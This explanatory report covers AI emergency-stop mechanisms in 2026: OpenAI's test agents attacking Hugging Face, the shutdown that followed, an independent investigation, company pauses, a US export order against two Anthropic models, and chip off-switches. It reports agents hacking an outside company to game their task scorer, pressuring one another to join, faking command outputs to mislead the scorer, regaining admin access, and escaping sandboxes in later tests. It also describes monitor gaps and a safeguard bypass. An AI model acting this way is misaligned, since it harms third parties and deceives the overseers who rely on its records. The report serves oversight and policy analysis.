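The attack on Hugging Face's systems began early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and within 13 hours agents had administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

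Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together revealed the attack. It cut the agents off on Monday 13 July and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company had also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

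Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were or which model they ran on. A developer's kill switch would not have helped that weekend, because Hugging Face didn't know which developer to call. It could still revoke access to its own systems, since a victim can do that without identifying the attacker.

Hugging Face first tried other companies' commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. A company that relies on hosted models for its emergency response should therefore check in advance that they will do this work.

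Hugging Face's intervention may not be the only reason the attack ended. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, a day before the company cut them off, and outside investigators could not establish why.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. That day a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

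### Stopping the agents took nine days

In the first hours of 20 July, staff ended six groups of processes the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing network access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI also shut down the container service it used for training, which supplies the closed computing environments where agents work.

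By 23 July staff had locked away the weights and reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference with the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. That was nine days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, even though every copy was on machines it controlled and nobody was resisting the order. Some of the delay may have done no harm, since the leftover version had little traffic. But an emergency plan that assumes a company can stop every copy of a model at once would have failed here.

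OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload, so staff evidently had no reliable way to do this in July. They also had to clean up after the agents, because ending a process does not remove what it has left on other machines. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

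The new rules would be fast enough if the monitors work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The total is about an hour, while the agents took 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination in case nobody answers the page.

This arithmetic starts when a monitor raises a flag, and in July OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on these tests. Agents may also evade a running monitor. In October the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it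 had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### What the surviving records revealed

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

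These records show that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, a motive nobody could have inferred from the damage. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the software they had to break into could not be exploited in the required way, and they wanted to trick the scorer into passing them anyway. They could already produce the secret codes that served as proof of success, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

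Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. A monitor reading this reasoning at the time would have found much to report.

The records are not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked the output of some of their own commands, so the transcript did not show what had really happened. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to find. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but the same technique could mislead a monitor or an investigator who relies on the transcript. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues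 saw no successful attempt to delete or alter messages, so they think it unlikely that agents did so, but they cannot rule it out.

Containment also limited the investigation. OpenAI had sensibly deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the investigators could not test how it would behave under different conditions. Because OpenAI kept the weights, somebody could still run those tests later in a secure setting. An emergency plan should cover what to preserve as well as what to stop, because restarting safely depends on knowing why the system misbehaved.

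OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window of 7 to 13 July, which matches the period on which the investigators did nearly all their work. The agreed questions excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned fixes would help. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings and the slow shutdown.

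Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that some of their judgment calls reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. That worry is reasonable when investigators need an invitation to get access, and it is a good reason not to rely on invitations.

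A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation when its terms were so restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law once an incident reaches a set severity. METR has also called for deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

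### Time to detection and time to disclosure

Other 2026 incidents took much longer to come to light. The table separates how long an incident went unnoticed from how long people who knew about it took to tell someone outside. The delay is a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Activity | Discovery | Disclosure | Time to detection | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
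| Hugging Face attack, discovered by the victim | From 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July, to the public | Under 3 days | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face attack, discovered by OpenAI | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July, to the victim; 21 July, to the public | 8–9 days | 1–2 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | 6–11 weeks | 10–40 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July, to the public | Unclear | 3–4 months in total |
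| Gemini incident | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | Unclear | 3–5 months in total |

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI took a long time to discover the Hugging Face attack but disclosed it quickly. If it had waited another week, Hugging Face would have known less about its attacker but suffered little extra damage, because Hugging Face had already cut the agents off. The disclosure delay mattered more in the Medicare case, because the Australian government had no warning from those who knew until 10 September, and an organisation that has not noticed an intrusion cannot respond by changing its passwords or checking its records.

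A legal duty to report would shorten the second delay, but only if it covered tests, which the AI Kill Switch Act may not. It would do little to shorten the first. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that looks hard for incidents creates legal obligations it could have avoided by not looking. A reporting law therefore needs to require monitoring too.

The table includes only a few cases that became public. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since July. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. That number is a good reason to conduct such reviews, but they find incidents long after anyone could have stopped them.

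### Promises to stop

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The commitments did not create a mechanism for stopping a running system, although press reports called them a kill switch. Each company chose its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it, and the agreement set no legal penalty for continuing past the threshold.

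Anthropic had made a more definite promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world gets the dangerous model anyway. But if two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither pauses, even if both would prefer to. The rule allows a pause only when competition is weak, although strong competition tempts companies to cut corners. It would make more sense alongside an agreement to pause together, with a way for each company to check that the others had paused.

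Transformer's headline was *The end of voluntary pauses*. By the end of September there had been several.

### The pauses of August and September

The companies chose to make all of these stops themselves, whereas the June order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Several of the stops affected reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

| What stopped | What caused it | How long it lasted | Who could check from outside |
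|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The July attack, along with concern about its coming Astra model | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | No known outsider |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | On hold until 28 August | No known outsider |
| Training and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October | No known outsider |
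| OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | No new date in the September reports | Anyone could see whether the model was on sale, but not the test results |
| Anthropic's external cyber tests and riskier training environments | Apparently its own test breaches | Several weeks for the training environments | No known outsider |

OpenAI said that its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of its models' abilities, and that it used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and tests continued. The company says the work caused significant costs and delays to its research, which is plausible, since idling its best models would set back a firm racing its competitors. But it announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, so outsiders had little chance to check it as it happened.

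In September OpenAI presented the August pause as proof that it keeps its promises. It had committed to slow or stop whenever going on would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". This is a weak trigger because someone has to judge when a risk has become unacceptable. An automatic trip in a chemical plant shuts the process down at a set temperature, so nobody in the control room has to decide whether it is too hot. OpenAI made its judgment in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked another company. A published threshold, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent, would have stopped the tests in late May.

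On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model again gained limited internet access despite the August repairs. OpenAI responded much better than in July, when it took eight days to notice the attack. It stopped the affected run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and it says the pause began the same day.

OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, when it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models, but it did not announce this until 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the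 weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

This was a more serious test than the checks before the restart on 7 July, because it looked for unknown weaknesses as well as repairing known ones. Still, "trivially" does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the July agents were very persistent. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The company that stood to lose from a longer pause therefore also decided when to end it. It may have decided correctly, but outsiders cannot tell from an account published three weeks later.

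On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI made the decision because of a test, before any harm to the public, but it is unclear whether it had set a pass mark in advance. Holding back a release protects customers and anyone they might use the model against. It does not prevent another incident like July's, because the model behind most of that attack was for internal use only. Rules that apply only once a model is on sale would not prevent one either.

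Anthropic reported its own pauses on 31 August, in a post on improving its alignment and security. It had halted cyber tests by outside parties and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It stopped only the activities that seemed most likely to cause another breach. A pause this narrow is harder for outsiders to check than a full one, because a data centre looks equally busy whichever training environments are in use.

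### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord's provision for an outside auditor could make the biggest difference to future pauses. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could establish whether training had stopped, which runs were exempt and what evidence the company had before it restarted. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a lot in six days if they get the records, but also that a company can exclude its own response to the incident from the investigation. An auditor under the accord would need the right to examine that response and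 publish the findings. A signatory that refused would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

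## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two months before the companies' own pauses, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The department used export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. This was the first known use of that power on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

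### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

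Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and according to the government, the company refused.

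The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reports that Amazon Web Services, which resells Anthropic's models, confirmed Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region. Anthropic's older models kept running.

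The two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June a second letter let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

| Who lost access | Model | When access returned | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | About two weeks |
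| Users of Anthropic's own apps and programming interface | Fable 5 | 1 July | About 19 days |
| Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Fable 5 | Soon after 1 July | Slightly longer |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion on 30 June | At least 18 days |

### How an export rule became an off switch

A licence requirement bars a company from exporting an item until the government approves the transaction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally creates such requirements by publishing a rule and inviting comments. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and stays private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking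 equipment to particular buyers in China.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

The order could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Applied to Fable 5, the rule shut out a Canadian working in Boston as well as Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

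Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address may reveal where a user is, but not their nationality. Many requests also come from other companies' software, without anyone logging in to Anthropic, so Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors. Because the order was already in force and prosecution was possible, Anthropic cut off all users. Reddie suggests that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the order more visible, but Anthropic could hardly have built a nationality check that evening, even if it had wanted to keep its American customers online.

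### Whether using a model counts as an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that such an order might control. He considers the weights the cleanest fit, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The government could also try to control dangerous outputs, on the theory that instructions for a cyberattack are controlled information. Lutnick's letter instead restricted access to the running models, which is the most doubtful of the three options.

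A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

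The government's best reply is that access can eventually transfer some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that giving a foreigner a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a controlled release.

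The order's worldwide scope also fits poorly with the regulation Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia. He used it to bar Canadians and Britons too. He also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face. That seems fair for the model weights, but the ban on access would have been vulnerable in court.

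Even if its legal basis were firm, export control would be a poor way to shut down a model in many of the worst cases, because it depends on a foreign recipient. If an American company lost control of an agent that American staff were running in its own data centre, there might be no export for BIS to forbid. A letter like Lutnick's could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the internal model behind most of July's attack while leaving their American colleagues free to keep running it.

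### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic had prioritized keeping a consumer product on sale over safety.

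Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, says the weaknesses found with it were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In the company's later, fuller tests, three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code to demonstrate an attack, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same.

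These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new. They are weaker evidence about what else someone could have done with the same bypass, because a technique shown on easy targets might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the bypass did not expose any ability unique to Mythos. The press accounts that Mondaq summarises were more alarming, describing access to previously unknown weaknesses and working attack code. The government has not published tests that would resolve the disagreement.

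A bypass of Fable 5 does not fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to chosen partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials also feared that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern would fit the military-intelligence regulation better than a bypass does.

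Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so their concern about hacking extended beyond Anthropic. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had turned down a request it received before the order.

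### The order as an emergency stop

Anthropic carried out the order in less than seven hours. OpenAI needed nine days in July to find and stop every version of its research model, but that was a harder job. Anthropic only had to refuse customers' requests and tell its cloud partners to do the same. It did not have to find saved copies or stop its American employees' work.

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners held the weights, so nobody else could keep running a copy. No attack was under way, so a slower shutdown might have done no harm. The case therefore doesn't show how fast a government could stop a developer that defied it, or a model whose weights a thief had already copied. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. This is right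 about weights that anyone can download, but not about hosted models, because their provider is also a chokepoint.

The order was fast but imprecise. It was aimed at foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, and it took away the partners' access to Mythos 5, which they were using for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's tests are right, other models that could find the same weaknesses stayed on the market, and an attacker could have switched to one of them that evening.

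A less drastic measure might have been enough. The weakness was in one of Fable 5's safeguards, and an improved classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, eventually fixed it. Until the classifier was ready, Anthropic could have sent every request that touched on cybersecurity to an older model and kept Fable 5 available for other work. It is unclear whether either side proposed this before 12 June.

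### Evidence and appeal

Lutnick gave Anthropic no specific explanation of the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had made the assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a serious flaw, but outsiders cannot tell whether there was one without seeing the assessment.

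Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally examine applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their approval. Skipping their review saves time in an emergency, but it also means that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to agree that the situation was an emergency.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case that a fast and sweeping suspension is the cautious course when a bypass might give foreigners dangerous abilities, and that the technical arguments can wait. A sensible emergency power should work this way, provided that someone independent hears the arguments afterwards, but in June nobody was required to. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the department that had issued the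 order would have decided the application.

Four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, what criteria would restore access and which official would decide. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem before the order. One of the four, Ted Lieu, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in July, so he evidently supported a federal off switch but not using one without published standards.

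Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The department lifted the controls a week later. A lawsuit is a slow remedy for a company that has lost a tool overnight. How quickly a court should review a shutdown order was a question for the bills that followed.

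### The price of getting the models back

The letter imposing the restriction applied "until further notice" and set no conditions for lifting it. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners, and cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases. The approved organisations and their foreign employees could then use Mythos 5 without a licence, as could Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using it. Semafor describes frustration among European officials and other US allies, who did not know when they would regain access.

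Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company. Anthropic also made commitments that had little to do with that weakness. It will give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside official testers, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. It says some of this continues existing work, and early testing may well be useful. But a company with its best product offline is in a weak position to refuse, and the government could keep asking for more until it was satisfied, because it had set no conditions in advance.

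Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks one, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This kind of graduated measure might have avoided the shutdown, but it gives programmers weaker answers to some legitimate questions. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return.

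### What the stop cost customers

Opus 4.8 was also the obvious substitute during the shutdown. Switching to it could be as simple as changing the model name in a customer's software, but the customer had to know everywhere that name appeared. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and coding systems for anything that called Fable 5, including software set to adopt the latest model automatically. It also warned them to check the substitute against their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any industry regulations. A bank or hospital might need to repeat its tests before relying on a different model.

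Buying the same model through several cloud companies gave no protection, because the order applied to the developer and every reseller had to comply. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) and calls frontier models "conditional infrastructure". A useful backup has to come from a different developer, or at least be a different model. Even a second American developer might not be enough for a foreign customer, because the same department could issue orders to both.

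The known disruption was fairly mild, probably because of the timing. Three days is not long enough for many businesses to come to depend on a new product, and they could go back to the older models they had been using the week before. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year, or against all of Anthropic's models at once, would have been far more disruptive, so June is not a reliable guide to the effects of a sudden stop.

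Anthropic had more at stake than most of its customers because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the government's potential to switch off Anthropic's models at will could cast doubt on the sale. The government also had reasons to settle. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

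### Rules in place of letters

Anthropic did not object to the government having an off switch. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company asked for a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The process the government used was plainly different from the one Anthropic had asked for, so the company could oppose this first use of regulation against it without contradicting its general support for regulation.

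Such a process would need a trigger, and Anthropic is drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's description of Amazon's discovery is accurate, the discovery would score low on at least the first two. The scale would give officials and companies a shared basis for debating a finding, which they lacked in June. The companies writing it sell or host the models it would apply to, so the government's own testers should do the scoring.

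OpenAI objected to a different part of the arrangement, the government's say over who could be a customer. When it released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, it had shared the list of participants with the government. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the company accepted this as a short-term step towards wider release, but did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". A list of approved customers is more precise than a worldwide shutdown, but it lets officials decide which businesses get the best tools first, and a company left off the list may never learn why.

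Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June that invites developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but he added that developers who stay out of it have learned from the order against Anthropic's models that the bureau can restrict who gets theirs. Anthropic had worked with the government before launching Fable 5 and still received a letter three days after the launch, so taking part evidently does not guarantee that a developer will avoid one.

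## Stopping AI through chips, data centres and networks

The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and because only Anthropic and its cloud partners held the weights. If a developer refused such an order, or if its system had already copied itself onto other people's machines, a government would have to act on the hardware or the networks instead.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) set out what a government would need to impose such a halt. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Most of the paper covers a planned halt, but an appendix lists measures for an emergency, such as an uncontrolled system running in a data centre.

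| Emergency measure | What it involves | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the system | Finding the machines it runs on, for instance from an internet address | It has spread to only a few places, and someone can identify them |
| Limiting its spread | Identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms; finding security holes before the system does | These businesses already make the checks, and people don't help the system get round them |
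| Last-resort shutdown | Switching off data centres; for copies on personal computers, perhaps parts of the power grid | Officials can reach the sites; nobody knows whether the wider measures would work |
| Circuit breakers | Automatic fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains | The operators installed them before the emergency |

A targeted shutdown depends on tracing the machines that are running the AI. At best, an internet address leads investigators to a few data centres. But if the copies are running on a large network of hijacked home computers, Barnett and colleagues concede that tracing them could be effectively impossible.

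Circuit breakers can work without tracing the cause of a problem. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices collapse without knowing whether a person, a faulty program or a rogue AI system is selling. This also makes them useful against unanticipated harms, although each protects only its own market or network.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how ready each measure was in mid-2025. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and restricting work at the data-centre level all rated "high", meaning that no technical obstacle remained. Tracking or restricting chips through built-in hardware features rated "low", meaning that no working prototype existed. They call the grades preliminary, but if the grades are roughly right, a government that wanted an emergency capability soon should begin with sales records and inspectors. They add that chips will get harder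 to track the longer a government waits.

### A chip that needs permission to run

There are two ways to build an off switch into a chip. With a remote disable command, the chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. This can work within seconds, but anyone who wants to keep the chip running can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the network. The alternative is a chip that runs only while it keeps receiving permits, so disconnecting it from the network eventually stops it. The dead man's handle on a train works in a similar way, applying the brakes if the driver lets go.

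*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, describes a permit cycle with five steps:

1. **Request.** A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a long random number. The chip's owner forwards it to whoever issues permits.
2. **Signature.** The issuer signs that number with a secret key and sends back the result, which is the permit.
3. **Check.** The block tests the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the chip.
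4. **Countdown.** If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it performs.
5. **Stop.** When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each permit is valid for only one random number, so an owner cannot reuse an old permit. The chip also contains no secret worth stealing, because the public key can check signatures but cannot produce them.

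A single security block would be easy to attack with the right laboratory equipment. Petrie therefore proposes putting thousands on each chip, every one controlling something small but essential, such as part of the circuit that adds numbers or routes data. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

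To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on each chip. Petrie imagines a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Attackers in computer security normally need to find only one hole, but this project would have to succeed thousands of times unless all the blocks shared a flaw. To guard against a shared flaw, he suggests mixing several block designs on each chip.

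The issuer can stop a chip without knowing where it is, which is an advantage over cutting the power. But it still needs to know which chips are running the dangerous system. Otherwise it must either refuse permits to everybody or let the system continue. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue permits for particular models or jobs and keep a tamper-resistant log of what each chip has done. That would considerably reduce the disruption to other users, but he leaves it to future work.

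### How long a permit should last

Suppose permits last 30 days. If the issuer decides to stop a chip the day after renewing its permit, the chip runs for another 29 days. If renewal dates are spread evenly across many chips, they run for an average of 15 more days. With one-hour permits, every chip stops within an hour. But if the permit service breaks down, lawful work also stops within an hour in every data centre that depends on it.

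The length of the permit is the longest the issuer may have to wait for chips to stop, and also the longest an outage can last before lawful users start losing the use of their chips. Shortening the permit reduces the wait but also leaves less time for repairs.

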